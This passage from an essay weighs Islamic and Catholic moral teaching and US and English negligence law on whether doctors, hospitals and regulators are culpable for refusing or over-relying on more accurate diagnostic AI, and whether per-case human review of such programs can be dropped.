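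According to Qur'an 5:32, the best-known verse on the subject, wrongly killing one person is like killing all humanity, and saving one person is like saving all humanity. The Qur'an presents this as God's decree for the Children of Israel, and the Mishnah has a close parallel (Sanhedrin 4:5). A critic can cite the verse against anyone who treats ten deaths a year as negligible. But the verse gives no reason to prefer an arrangement that saves 20 people to one that saves 10, because it likens saving even one person to saving everyone.

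For such choices, AbuTaleb and colleagues recommend a method jurists call the jurisprudence of balancing. It applies when benefits compete, when some harm is unavoidable, or when one technology brings both benefits and harms. Benefits to more people generally come first, and preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits.

This last principle covers the harm done when a doctor misses a cancer as well as any harm done by a new program. If people will die under either arrangement, defenders of the human check can't use the principle to justify keeping the familiar one, and jurists have to look for the lesser harm.

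AbuTaleb and colleagues add that balancing does not apply where the law clearly forbids an action. Muslim jurists, like Catholic theologians, must therefore ask whether delegating the decision is wrong in itself. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, ruled on AI in general in *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The resolution permits people to develop and use AI on six conditions, including that it have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, and protect people's rights.

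The jurists did not reserve any kind of decision to human beings, so a Muslim critic doesn't have to argue against a rule like the Vatican's. But the jurists didn't discuss medicine, so their resolution does not approve treatment without a doctor.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's earlier *Resolution No. 67 (5/7) Medical Treatments* (1992) requires patients to accept treatment if going without it may lead to death, the loss of an organ or disability, or if the disease may spread to others. Treatment is desirable if going without it would only weaken the body, and otherwise optional. It becomes undesirable if it risks complications worse than the disease.

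Many earlier jurists were less demanding because they were less sure that medicine worked. Al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, distinguished remedies that certainly work, such as bread for hunger, from those that probably work, such as the medicines of his day. In his view, a starving person must eat, but a sick person could decline medicine and trust in God. By the same reasoning, the duty to use a program should grow stronger as trials show more clearly that patients die without it.

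Resolution 67 concerns whether to accept treatment at all, and a patient with a competent radiologist is already receiving care. In the invented region, the risk of death from a missed finding was 1 in 2,500 per scan when a doctor used the program and about 1 in 2,860 when the program worked alone. If every choice that "may" lead to death created an obligation, the patient would have to choose the program alone, and she would also have to look for a third and a fourth radiologist. Jurists would need to set a limit. *Islamic bioethics of ordinary and extraordinary means of medical treatment*, a thesis that starts from the same rule on obligatory treatment, discusses a distinction like the Catholic one that might provide this limit.

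### The unqualified healer and the competent one

The Islamic law of medical liability starts from a saying attributed to Muhammad that anyone who practises medicine without being known as a practitioner is liable. The saying appears as *Sunan Abi Dawud 4586*, in one of the main Sunni collections of such sayings (hadith). Abu Dawud, who compiled the collection in the ninth century, said he didn't know whether it was sound and noted that only one man had transmitted it. Al-Albani, a modern hadith scholar, graded it *hasan* (good), one step below the most reliable grade.

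A second version, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4587*, makes the healer liable when he harms the patient. One of its narrators limits this liability to opening veins, cutting and cauterising. On that view, someone who only gave advice would not be liable, and the supplier of a program that only reads scans might not be either.

In a passage reprinted as *The Danger of Ignorant People Delving into Medical Issues* (2016), Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century jurist from Damascus, holds an ignorant healer responsible for a harmful prescription as well, if the patient trusted his skill. He notes that the Arabic verb in the saying suggests someone forcing himself into a role that isn't his. The fault lies partly in deceiving the patient, so Ibn al-Qayyim does not hold the healer liable if the patient knew he was ignorant and still agreed.

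A licensed doctor is known as a practitioner, and she deceives nobody if she is honest about what she can do. This weakens an argument a critic might make, that every doctor is ignorant compared with a much better program. The argument is stronger if she knows that a better program disagreed with her and doesn't tell the patient, because he then trusts her judgment without knowing a fact that might have changed his mind.

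The rules are more lenient toward competent healers. In the Hanafi school, one of the four main Sunni schools of law, other hired workers must pay for damage to what a customer entrusts to them. *Medical Liability in Medieval Islamic Law and Practice* explains that a medical practitioner does not have to pay for harm if he had permission and followed accepted professional procedure.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy kept both conditions and made them more specific in its *Resolution No. 142 (8/15) Doctors’ Liability* (2004). Under the resolution, a doctor is liable if he acts without permission, deceives the patient, is negligent, or makes a mistake that his peers do not make. He is also liable if he fails to do his medical duty in an emergency. For mistakes and negligence, he faces criminal liability only if the mistake was gross.

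In its 2018 resolution *Doctor’s Liability for Non-Intentional Medical Errors from an Islamic Perspective*, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy distinguished a doctor's negligence from predictable complications, accidents outside his control and failures caused by an institution's poor equipment. The jurists also called for the machines, laboratories and information needed to diagnose disease accurately. They weren't discussing AI, but a Muslim critic could reasonably argue that a proven diagnostic program now belongs on that list.

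### A doctor who follows the program and one who ignores it

The fullest application of these rules to AI is *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues, 2024), from the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH), a health-policy organisation in Qatar. It argues that a program can't be accountable for a medical error. Mainstream Muslim scholars hold that in the created world only humans, angels and jinn (spirits) are accountable to God. Al-Zarkashi, a fourteenth-century scholar, thought that the mental capacity this requires is a gift from God and not a skill anyone can acquire. As with the Vatican's account of moral agency, a lower error rate would not change a program's status.

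But Ghaly and colleagues use this as a reason to decide which people are liable, not to forbid delegation. If a licensed program injures someone, the licensing authority may be liable instead of the doctor. The designers may be liable if the design was at fault, as may data scientists if they used biased data without justification. A doctor who uses an unlicensed program without properly informing the patient should be liable.

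They also disagree in part with Catholic Health Australia about programs that nobody can explain. In their view, a doctor who can't see how such a program works isn't ignorant in the legal sense, because nobody has access to that information. They would prefer programs that are both accurate and transparent, but a doctor using an opaque one must still assess how well it works and tell the patient about its benefits, risks and limits. Where an opaque program is more accurate, this approach would probably save more lives. It also depends more on good testing, since doctors would be less likely to spot a flaw in the program's reasoning.

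Ghaly and colleagues concentrate on injuries from using AI. The Academy's 2004 rule about mistakes that a doctor's peers don't make can be extended to a doctor who ignores an AI program. In each case in the table, the patient is harmed because the doctor chose wrongly.

| What the doctor did | Is she liable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a licensed program with the patient's informed consent | Probably not, though the regulator or designer may be | She had permission and followed accepted procedure |
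| Followed an unlicensed program without telling the patient | Yes | The patient didn't know what he was agreeing to |
| Ignored a program that few of her colleagues use | Probably not | Her peers would have made the same mistake |
| Ignored, for no good reason, a program that most of her colleagues rely on | Probably, but criminally only if the mistake was gross | Her peers would not have made the mistake |

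The last two rows could involve the same doctor, program and patient's death, and differ only in what the doctor's colleagues do. On this reading, Islamic law gives doctors little incentive to adopt a better program early, even if it would save many lives, but a strong incentive to use it once it becomes normal practice. A doctor who departs from normal practice has some protection if a respected minority of experts would support her, so overriding the program for a recognised medical reason need not make her liable.

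But courts enforce only part of the duty. Ghaly and colleagues describe a doctor's accountability to God as higher and more comprehensive than her legal liability. If she ignored the program out of pride, knowing it was better, she might still be at fault before God even if she won in court because few of her colleagues used it.

### Whether the duty attaches to the result or to the care

Both traditions mainly judge people by the care they take. In an Arabic article on medical errors in Islamic law, Mohammed Al Olama gives the basic principle that a physician owes the patient the necessary care but not a particular outcome. Similarly, in the Catechism, a person's guilt for an unintended death depends on whether he had a proportionate reason for what he did. Jesus presents the Samaritan as the wounded man's neighbour because of what he did for him, and Luke doesn't mention whether the man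 survived.

In Islamic law, an unqualified healer who deceives a patient about his skill and harms him must pay compensation, however hard he tried to help. The more qualified a healer is, the more his liability depends on his care rather than the result. This makes testing and licensing especially important for a program, because only the people who build, approve and use it can take care in a moral sense.

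If a doctor examines a scan carefully and overrides the program in good faith, neither the Christian nor the Islamic tradition will condemn her merely because the program turns out to have been right. This seems at first to favour the defenders of human judgment, since a critic can't prove that she did wrong by pointing to the patient's death.

But care includes choosing how to help. If the Samaritan had carried two bandages and known that one often came loose, it would have been careless to use that one without a reason. The only way to know which bandage is safer is to look at what usually happens when people use each. Past results therefore matter even to someone who judges an act by the care taken, because they are evidence available before the decision.

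This evidence matters more to rule-makers than to a doctor reading one scan, who may have good reason to trust her own judgment in a particular case. An official with good evidence that a human check leads to deaths every year can't call it a careful choice just because nobody knows in advance which patients will die. Unless delegation is wrong in itself, he needs a reason for the check serious enough to justify those deaths.

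## Culpable negligence and the refusal of a more accurate system

Few people who refuse a more accurate system want anyone to die. A critic who blames them for the deaths that follow therefore has to accuse them of culpable negligence, a blameworthy failure to do what they could and should have done to prevent harm. Catholic theologians and secular courts have both developed tests for it. The theologians ask whether a person deserves blame, while civil courts mainly ask whether he must pay for the harm, so a doctor can pass one test and fail the other.

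### Aquinas on care, accidents and ignorance

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of later Catholic moral teaching, defines negligence in his *Summa Theologiae* as a lack of due solicitude, the alert attention that gets a person to do what he should (*Question 54. Negligence*, New Advent's online translation). Solicitude belongs to prudence, the virtue of choosing the right means to a good end. Aquinas cites the scholar Isidore, who derived "negligent" from the Latin *nec eligens*, "not choosing".

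Aquinas distinguishes negligence from laziness, which is slackness in carrying out a choice, and from precipitation, which is acting without taking counsel. A hospital board that never gets round to choosing between two systems, though it knows one misses fewer tumours, is negligent in his sense. A board that buys a program after a sales demonstration, without consulting anyone who has tested it, is guilty of precipitation. Both boards lack prudence, so his account counts against rash adoption as much as careless refusal.

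Aquinas usually treats negligence as a minor sin. It becomes a mortal sin, one that cuts a person off from God, when someone omits something necessary for salvation or has lost the love of God, especially through contempt. He discusses accidental killing separately, which may explain why this seems lenient for a fault that can kill a patient. CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, has the article on accidental killing on the same page as *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*.

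In that article, a person whose action results in a death is guilty if the action was unlawful or he failed to take due care, and otherwise he is not. Aquinas's example is Lamech, who in Jewish tradition killed a man he had mistaken for a wild animal. Hunting was lawful, but Lamech hadn't taken enough care to identify his target.

Aquinas adds that someone who fails to remove a cause of death "whereas he ought to remove it" is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. A critic could apply this to an official who keeps a human check that leads to deaths. But the official is guilty only if he ought to remove the check, which is what the two sides disagree about. A defender of the check can also use Aquinas's rule about unlawful acts. If handing a decision to a machine were wrong in itself, a hospital that did so would be guilty of the deaths the program caused, however carefully it had tested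 the program. This defence depends on an absolute prohibition, and the case for one is weak where the aim is to heal.

Carelessness is often a failure to know something. Aquinas calls ignorance "invincible" if study cannot overcome it, and he doesn't count it as a sin. Ignorance is vincible if a person could have removed it by reasonable effort, and it is a sin only if it concerns something he was bound to know. According to the same article on IntraText, we are bound to know whatever we need in order to do our duty rightly, and some of what we must know differs from person to person.

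A radiologist therefore has to know which tools find tumours reliably, but her patient doesn't have to. Aquinas also says that people needn't know particular, changeable facts "except in some individual case". A family doctor has no duty to know how every diagnostic program performs, but she should check how well one performs before relying on it for a patient.

Ogle (2022), in *You Should Have Known*, draws on Aquinas to argue that people can sometimes be accountable for sins they are completely unaware of. He also warns that blame can breed resentment and mistrust when it goes too far. Both points apply to medicine. A doctor can read her professional body's guidance in an evening, so she has little excuse for missing a warning that has been in it for three years. But she can't run a trial on 100,000 scans, and if nobody has run one, her ignorance of what it would show is invincible.

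### Probable opinions and the safer course

Doctors often have to act when experts disagree. Catholic theologians of the seventeenth century argued about a similar problem, whether a person may do something that some good authorities permit and others forbid. They called an opinion "probable" if it had good arguments or respected authors behind it, even if the opposite opinion had better ones. Probabilists, many of them Jesuits, held that a person could safely follow such an opinion. Their opponents thought this excused almost anything, since someone who wanted to sin could usually find an author who permitted it.

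In March 1679, under Pope Innocent XI, the Holy Office in Rome condemned a list of lax moral claims. According to Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*, the list begins with three claims about probability:

- In giving a sacrament, a priest may abandon the safer opinion about what makes it valid and follow a merely probable one.
- A judge may probably decide a case by the less probable opinion.
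- A person always acts prudently when he relies on a probability, "however slight".

The condemnation didn't end the dispute. A year later, the Holy Office told Tirso González, a Jesuit who opposed probabilism, that he could freely preach and defend the more probable opinion, according to Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*. Another opponent, Henricus de Sancto Ignatio, claimed in a chapter heading of *Ethica Amoris, Sive Theologia Sanctorum* (1709) that the 1679 decree had overthrown probabilism's main foundations. He overstated the decree's effect, because the third condemnation concerned only slight probabilities, and probabilists could still defend opinions with solid support.

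The rule about sacraments matters most for medicine. If a priest baptises a child with a liquid that is probably water but turns out not to be, the child remains unbaptised however good the priest's reasons were. The manualists, who wrote the handbooks from which priests learned moral theology, reasoned in the same way about physicians. A drug works or fails whatever the physician's reasons for giving it, so he must choose the safer remedy when he has one and may try a doubtful one only when he has nothing better. Their usual comparison was to a hunter who sees a shape in the bushes and may not shoot even if it is probably a deer.

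This rule seems to apply to a doctor who trusts her own judgment over a better instrument. Even if her belief in her own reading is sincere and reasonable, it won't help a patient whose tumour she missed. However, the rule requires the safer course, which isn't always what the more accurate source recommends. If a program flags a shadow that the doctor is 95% sure is harmless, the safer course is usually another test. The same is true if the program clears the scan but the doctor sees a suspicious lump, even if the program is right more often than she is.

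So the manualists' rule would have doctors heed a serious warning from either source. That supports the weak form of the outcome objection but counts against the strong form, because removing the doctor also removes her warnings. The rule is less useful when both courses are dangerous. A doctor who must choose between the risk of a blood clot and the risk of bleeding has no safe option and can only follow the best estimate. If the program's estimates are better than hers, and she knows nothing relevant about the patient that the program lacks, she has no good reason to prefer her own.

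The condemned claim about judges may apply to bail. A judge who jails a man on a hunch, when a score that predicts better than her hunches rates him low-risk, seems to be deciding by the less probable opinion. But this criticism doesn't apply to a judge who releases a high-risk man out of mercy, because she needn't believe his risk is low.

### Judge Hand's formula and the tugboat radios

Secular courts have a more explicit way to compare risks. In 1947 the American federal judge Learned Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. He reasoned that someone is negligent if he omits a precaution when:

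B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the harm. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is more precisely how much the precaution lowers that probability.

In the invented region from earlier, the program that helps doctors costs $5 a scan and saves 20 lives a year, or one for every 10,000 scans. If a court values a life at $10 million, P × L is $1,000 a scan. Under the formula, refusing to spend the $5 would be negligent, even if the true benefit were only a hundredth of the region's estimate.

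The formula is harder to apply to the strong form, because the result depends on the chance of a rare fault. Removing the doctors saved another ten lives a year, worth $500 a scan, and would also save the doctors' fees. On those figures alone, keeping them may seem negligent. But suppose an update could introduce a fault that doctors would have caught and that otherwise kills 120 people before anyone notices. If the chance of this is 1 in 10 each year, the expected loss is 12 lives a year, more than the ten saved. If it is 1 in 20, the expected loss is six. A trial probably wouldn't reveal such a rare fault, so a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

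Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects that the formula needs values people can reasonably know, and that opaque programs make these hard to estimate for an individual patient. She adds that better overall results can conceal worse care for some groups of patients. Her point about individual patients is a good one, but it applies less to a hospital's general policy, because a hospital can measure a program's error rate, both overall and for particular groups, without understanding how the program reaches its answers.

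Hand's other well-known negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned people who were slow to adopt a new device. In 1928 a storm off the Atlantic coast sank barges towed by two tugboats. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Hand conceded that coastal carriers had no general custom of supplying radios and that some courts treated following custom as a full defence. He still held the owners responsible, because a suitable radio was cheap and, he wrote, a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

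The ruling is slightly narrower than its reputation. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) explains that some tugs carried radios and others didn't, so Hand wasn't overriding a settled custom against them. That makes the case closer to medicine today, where some hospitals use diagnostic programs and others don't. But a radio only passed on a forecast that the captain could weigh for himself, and nobody proposed giving it control of the tug, so the case is a precedent only for the weak form, not the strong one.

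American courts long accepted customary practice as a defence more readily from doctors than from tugboat owners. A doctor who had done what other doctors customarily did was usually not held negligent. By 2009 almost half the states had replaced this rule with a test of reasonable care, according to a study that Froomkin and colleagues cite. Washington's supreme court had gone further in 1974, in *Helling v. Carey*. Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held that they should have, because the test was cheap and the damage from the disease was severe. Many people criticised the decision, and no other court followed it directly.

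### What malpractice law may require of doctors

Froomkin and colleagues predict that once a program is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, American malpractice law will make using it the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a competent practitioner. By "better" they mean that it makes fewer errors of one kind, such as missed disease, without making more of the other, such as false alarms. A hospital that didn't use the program would then risk liability whenever it misdiagnosed a patient.

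Froomkin and colleagues point out that courts have accepted new technology before. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for emergency crews in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. Courts took longer to require X-rays than Froomkin and colleagues imply by quoting a claim that this happened "very quickly". Doctors had X-rays from the late 1890s, but in 1910 a Washington court still refused to treat the lack of one as clear negligence. In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence. AI programs may spread faster because a hospital can send scans to a distant computer instead of buying a machine.

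The prediction also covers doctors who use the program but disagree with it. Froomkin and colleagues argue that if the program has a better record, a doctor who overrides it risks severe malpractice liability if she turns out to be wrong, and her insurer may forbid her to override it. The law would then favour removing the human check even though no legislature had decided to remove it.

Froomkin and colleagues want to prevent this because of its possible effect on outcomes. Today's programs learn largely from the judgments of human doctors. If programs made nearly all the diagnoses, later programs would learn mainly from earlier ones, and a mistake that every program shared could go unnoticed for years. They therefore propose that the standard of care require a program plus a meaningful review by a doctor. They admit this would be expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford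 the care.

This gives defenders of human judgment an argument that a critic who counts deaths has to take seriously, because a check that leads to deaths now might save more lives later. But it doesn't justify a check on every case, since doctors could keep diagnosing a random tenth of patients without the program, and that might supply the data. A short objection published by Equitable Growth is that doctors stay involved anyway, because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. That is true of a tumour that a surgeon removes and a pathologist examines, but less true of a healthy-looking scan that nobody checks again.

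If doctors with a program do better than the program alone, Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to require both without any change in the law, unless the combination costs too much. Berz cites a recent study in which groups combining people and AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than either did alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. But when Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments, they found that combining people and AI gave worse results than AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people, so a court would need evidence about the particular task.

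English law has not gone as far as Froomkin and colleagues expected American law to go. Berz concludes that doctors in England have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. A doctor who ignores a program can therefore defend herself by showing that responsible colleagues would have ignored it too, as she could under the Islamic rule about mistakes that a doctor's peers don't make. Under *Bolitho* (1997), however, this defence fails if the colleagues' opinion has no logical basis.

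Berz proposes that a doctor should have to justify refusing a program only when three conditions hold:

1. Regulators have approved the program for this use.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments, has endorsed it.
3. The doctor can learn what the program is for, how it was tested and, in clinical terms, why it gave this answer.

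A doctor could then answer that the program was unavailable, that it wasn't designed for patients like this one, or that an informed patient had refused it, but unease about computers would not be an adequate answer.

Like Catholic Health Australia's request for explainable systems, the third condition could rule out the most accurate program. Berz thinks the condition is justified even so, because a doctor who can't question a recommendation can't exercise professional judgment about it. Her argument is a better reason to excuse the doctor than for a hospital to do without the program. Doctors have long relied on good trials to prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood.

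She also argues that a program which beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, so a patient who sues would have to show that the program was better in his case. Some doctors are surely better than the program, but many more probably believe they are, and the record of bail judges who overrode a risk score is a reason to doubt such confidence. A doctor who relies on her superior skill should have some evidence for it, such as a record of how her past disagreements with the program turned out.

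Jurors may see these cases differently from lawyers. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly if he had accepted it. When it recommended non-standard care, they were not similarly lenient if he had rejected the advice and given standard care.

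A doctor therefore can't assume that overriding an unusual recommendation is the legally safe choice. But the participants answered a survey alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case as a jury would. They also answered before most people had used a language model, and attitudes may have changed since.

American legal writers still disagree about how much the law should expect of doctors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that much of the work of governing medical AI falls on individual clinicians, and that a growing body of research shows they are poorly prepared for it. He thinks the idea that physicians bear final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. If he is right, a court that blamed only the doctor for overriding or following a program would often be blaming the person with the least power over how well the arrangement worked.

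### Negligent reliance

A hospital can also be negligent because it trusts a program too much. Fetal heart monitoring is a useful precedent. Froomkin and colleagues report that early studies predicted it would halve deaths during labour, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined these predictions, but American juries kept finding doctors negligent, and hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85% of births. If a court treats a promising machine as the standard of care too early, doctors may find it hard to stop using it.

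Hand's formula also applies to testing. Suppose a hospital could check a new program against its own past scans for $200,000. Programs sometimes do much worse in a new hospital, as Epic's sepsis program did in Michigan. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 10, a bad program would kill eight patients before anyone noticed, and each life is worth $10 million. Then P × L is 0.1 × 8 × $10 million, or $8 million. The hospital would be negligent to skip the test, even though the program would probably have passed it.

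Berz gives the example of a doctor who relies on a program that looks for early brain tumours. The program misses one, the doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour the damage is irreversible. Berz thinks the doctor's reliance would at first sight be reasonable if NICE had recommended the program. It could still be negligent if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour, if the doctor used the program for a purpose outside its instructions, or if nobody had tested the program on patients like this one.

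A doctor can also misunderstand a correct result. Berz describes a screening test that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. In a group of 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, it will flag 9 of them and about 89 of the 990 healthy women. A flagged woman therefore has about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor might tell her it is 90%. Someone who uses a program without understanding this can frighten patients and order needless treatment, even when the program works as its makers promised.

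Patients are entitled to know a program's limits. Under English law a doctor must tell them about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that this includes a program's known weakness in a group to which the patient belongs. If nobody has tested the program in that group, she thinks the doctor may have no duty to mention it. That seems too lenient, because it gives a hospital a reason not to test.

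Records will matter in such cases. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court was readier to believe a worker because his employer hadn't measured the noise its workers were exposed to. Berz expects judges to reason similarly about a hospital that deletes a program's outputs or never records how its doctors responded. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

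### What someone must know before refusal is a fault

The moral and legal tests for negligence can give different results. English courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent member of her specialty, so a trainee who does her best can still be negligent in law. Aquinas would blame her only if she could have known or done better. He would blame a doctor who knows that a program is safer but ignores it because her colleagues do, even though she might win in court under *Bolam*.

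To show that a refusal was culpable in the moral sense, a critic would have to establish that the person knew the following, or could have found it out with reasonable effort:

- Independent tests show that patients do better under the arrangement he refused than under the one he kept.
- Those tests included patients and hospitals reasonably like his own.
- He could lawfully use the system and could afford it.
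- He had no information about this patient, or about a fault in the system, that made the general result a poor guide.

Showing that a program outperformed doctors working alone doesn't satisfy the first item, whether the person refused to use the program or refused to remove the doctors. Even if he knew everything on the list, his refusal would be justified if a weightier duty forbade using the system. A critic also has to judge him by the evidence he had at the time. Berz notes that English courts don't hold people liable for risks that nobody yet knew about.

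Religious conviction can excuse only some refusals. Suppose a Catholic radiologist won't look at a program's warnings because she believes the Vatican forbids it. Paragraph 72 of *Antiqua et nova* welcomes AI that assists diagnosis, and she could learn this by reading the note, so her ignorance is vincible. A radiologist who looks at the warnings but insists on deciding for herself is much easier to excuse. She has followed paragraph 74 as it was probably meant, and if more patients die as a result, the question is whether the Vatican was right to issue it.

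### Fault in the clinician, the hospital and the authority

The people who decide how to use a program have different powers, so they can be negligent in different ways.

| Who decides | Negligent refusal | Negligent reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Dismisses a well-tested program's warning for no reason connected with the patient | Accepts an answer that conflicts with the patient's symptoms |
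| Hospital | Doesn't buy a proven program that it could afford | Uses a program without testing it on its own patients |
| Authority that makes the rule | Keeps a human check without examining evidence that it leads to deaths | Lifts the check on the strength of the developer's figures |

A clinician usually controls only her own decision about one patient. If hospital policy requires her to approve every scan, she isn't to blame for the check, though she is responsible for how she carries it out. Aquinas blames people for failing to remove a danger they ought to remove, and nobody is obliged to do what is beyond their power. At most, she has a duty to report any harm she can see the check causing, but she often sees too few cases to notice a pattern.

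The hospital sees many more cases than any one doctor. It can compare its doctors' decisions with later diagnoses, and it decides how long they have to review each scan. If it gives a doctor ten seconds and she approves a mistake, the fault is largely the hospital's. Berz would likewise shift part of the burden of justification from individual clinicians to the institutions that design, approve and endorse these systems. This is fair as long as clinicians can still be blamed for their own failures. A doctor who ignores a clear warning because she is in a hurry to go home is more at fault if the hospital has good policies.

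The authority that makes the rule affects the most people and can usually find out the most. No single doctor could collect enough scans to tell whether the program alone does better than doctors with the program. A health ministry in the invented region could find out in about 14 months by randomly assigning scans to the two arrangements, so its ignorance would be vincible. If early tests on past scans had given good reason to think the program safe enough to try, a ministry that kept the check for ten years without running the trial could not use the uncertainty of the evidence as an excuse.

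Even an authority that knows the facts can treat people unfairly. According to a work of Catholic moral theology on the website Catholic Bridge, someone who foresees that an otherwise acceptable act will lead to a death must ask whether accepting that death is "fair and merciful", and accepting it is wrongful killing if it isn't. Officials who keep a human check could ask whether they would still want it if their own children were among the patients. Officials who want to remove the check should ask whether they would still want to remove it if their children were among the patients the program serves worst.

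Unlike a health ministry, a church seldom runs trials, and it may have reasons for its rule that no trial could test. But religious leaders often add that human judgment protects patients. That is a factual claim, and those who use it to defend a rule that binds thousands of hospitals have a duty to find out whether it is true.

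## Keeping human responsibility without a human check on every case

A hospital can stop requiring a doctor to approve each of an AI program's results and still keep people responsible for the program. People can decide where it may act, test it, monitor its results, switch it off if those results get worse, and answer for the harm it does. Regulators usually ask for more. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Whether the less demanding arrangement would satisfy the non-delegation teaching depends on what it means to keep a decision human.

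### Taking the radiologist out of a spinal scan

A detailed argument for this arrangement concerns Spine AI, a program that researchers in Singapore built to read MRI scans of the lower back. It measures the severity of lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spaces around the nerves that can cause disabling pain. The developers recommended keeping a radiologist at the centre of the process because they thought doctors were unlikely to accept a fully automated system. In 2024, one of them and a group of bioethicists argued that hospitals could eventually let the program read these scans without a radiologist.

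They divide the patient's path into seven steps. The table shows who would do each one under their proposal.

| Step | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| 1. First visit | Clinician |
| 2. Scan | Scanning staff |
| 3. Marking out the anatomy on the images | Program |
| 4. Grading the narrowing at each place | Program |
| 5. Diagnosis of stenosis | Program |
| 6. Prognosis | Clinician |
| 7. Recommendation about treatment | Clinician |

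Only the radiologist's review would disappear. A clinician would still see the patient before and after the scan, and a surgeon would look at the images before deciding whether to operate, so people would probably catch a false alarm in time. Patients rarely meet the radiologist, so the bioethicists doubt that patients would find their care less human.

They would allow this change wherever three criteria hold:

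1. The program does the task at least as well as human experts.
2. An error would put patients at little risk.
3. The speed, accuracy and savings would greatly improve people's wellbeing.

On the first criterion, Spine AI performed about as well as specialist radiologists in a test. With its help, less experienced readers raised their kappa score from 0.6 to 0.9, the same as a specialist's. Kappa measures how far readers agree beyond what chance would produce, so a high score doesn't prove that they are right. The comparison also depends on what we count as the task, because a radiologist who looks at the spine may notice a tumour or an infection, which a program built to measure narrowing could miss even if its measurements were perfect.

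With the program's help, a radiologist's report takes about 3 minutes instead of 10. For the 67,000 such scans done in Singapore each year, this would save about 7,800 hours, worth up to 780,000 Singapore dollars. But a hospital gets that saving while keeping the radiologist. Removing her would save at most the remaining 3 minutes a scan, or 3,350 hours a year. In a rich country, then, most of the time saved supports only the weak form of the outcome objection, that doctors must use the program's help.

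### Low risk, and scans that nobody reads

Spine AI meets the second criterion because stenosis doesn't kill people, but that also makes the example of little use to a critic who is counting deaths. In the earlier formula for avoidable deaths, a low-risk task is one where f, the chance that an error is fatal, is close to zero. The criterion therefore excludes many of the cases the outcome objection relies on, such as missed cancers and wrong doses of powerful drugs.

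The bioethicists' argument is stronger for poor regions, where patients may wait months for a diagnosis and some scans go unread. Suppose a poor district takes 10,000 chest scans a year that nobody reads, and 40 in every 1,000 show something dangerous. A program that misses 7 of those 40, like the one in the invented region, would find 330 of the district's 400 dangerous cases. If one dangerous miss in 20 leads to a death, the program would save 16 or 17 lives, provided somebody could treat the patients. In the invented region, where doctors already used the program, removing the doctors prevented only ten misses per 10,000 scans, which saved half a life.

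The second criterion, read literally, would forbid the program in the poor district because its errors could be fatal. The bioethicists don't seem to want this. They describe automation as more urgent where the stakes are higher, and report that Hong Kong has tried using a system to detect bleeding inside the skull without a human check. A more consistent test would compare the risk of an error with the risk patients face under the best available alternative. The program would easily pass this test in the district, but passing would be harder in a city with plenty of radiologists.

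The outcome objection makes essentially that comparison. The stricter criterion is still useful where good readers are available, because trials may miss a rare and dangerous fault. A city hospital loses little by waiting for more evidence if its doctors already use the program, but the district loses 16 people a year by waiting.

Religious concern for the poor could be a reason either to oppose the software or to introduce it. In paragraph 76 of its note on AI, the Vatican warns against a "medicine for the rich", and a health system in which the rich had doctors and the poor had only software would be unjust. But withholding the software wouldn't give the poor doctors. In its congress statement, the Vatican also asks that all patients benefit from new technology, wherever they live and whatever they earn. A government could meet both concerns by introducing the software in the district and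 continuing to train radiologists, so that the software didn't become an excuse for never hiring any.

### Price's proposal for AI without constant oversight

Price, the law professor who thinks clinicians are poorly prepared to govern medical AI, starts from the same shortage of experts. He told Michigan Law that if an ophthalmologist must check every answer from a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work, the tool loses its value to patients who have no ophthalmologist.

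According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited tasks and train them for as long as they remain involved. A clinician might have to explain a result kindly to the patient, for example, or verify that it is correct. These tasks require different skills. In the longer term, Price wants the FDA to make developers test how their programs perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, including in places with little medical expertise. Once a program was in use, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples of its work.

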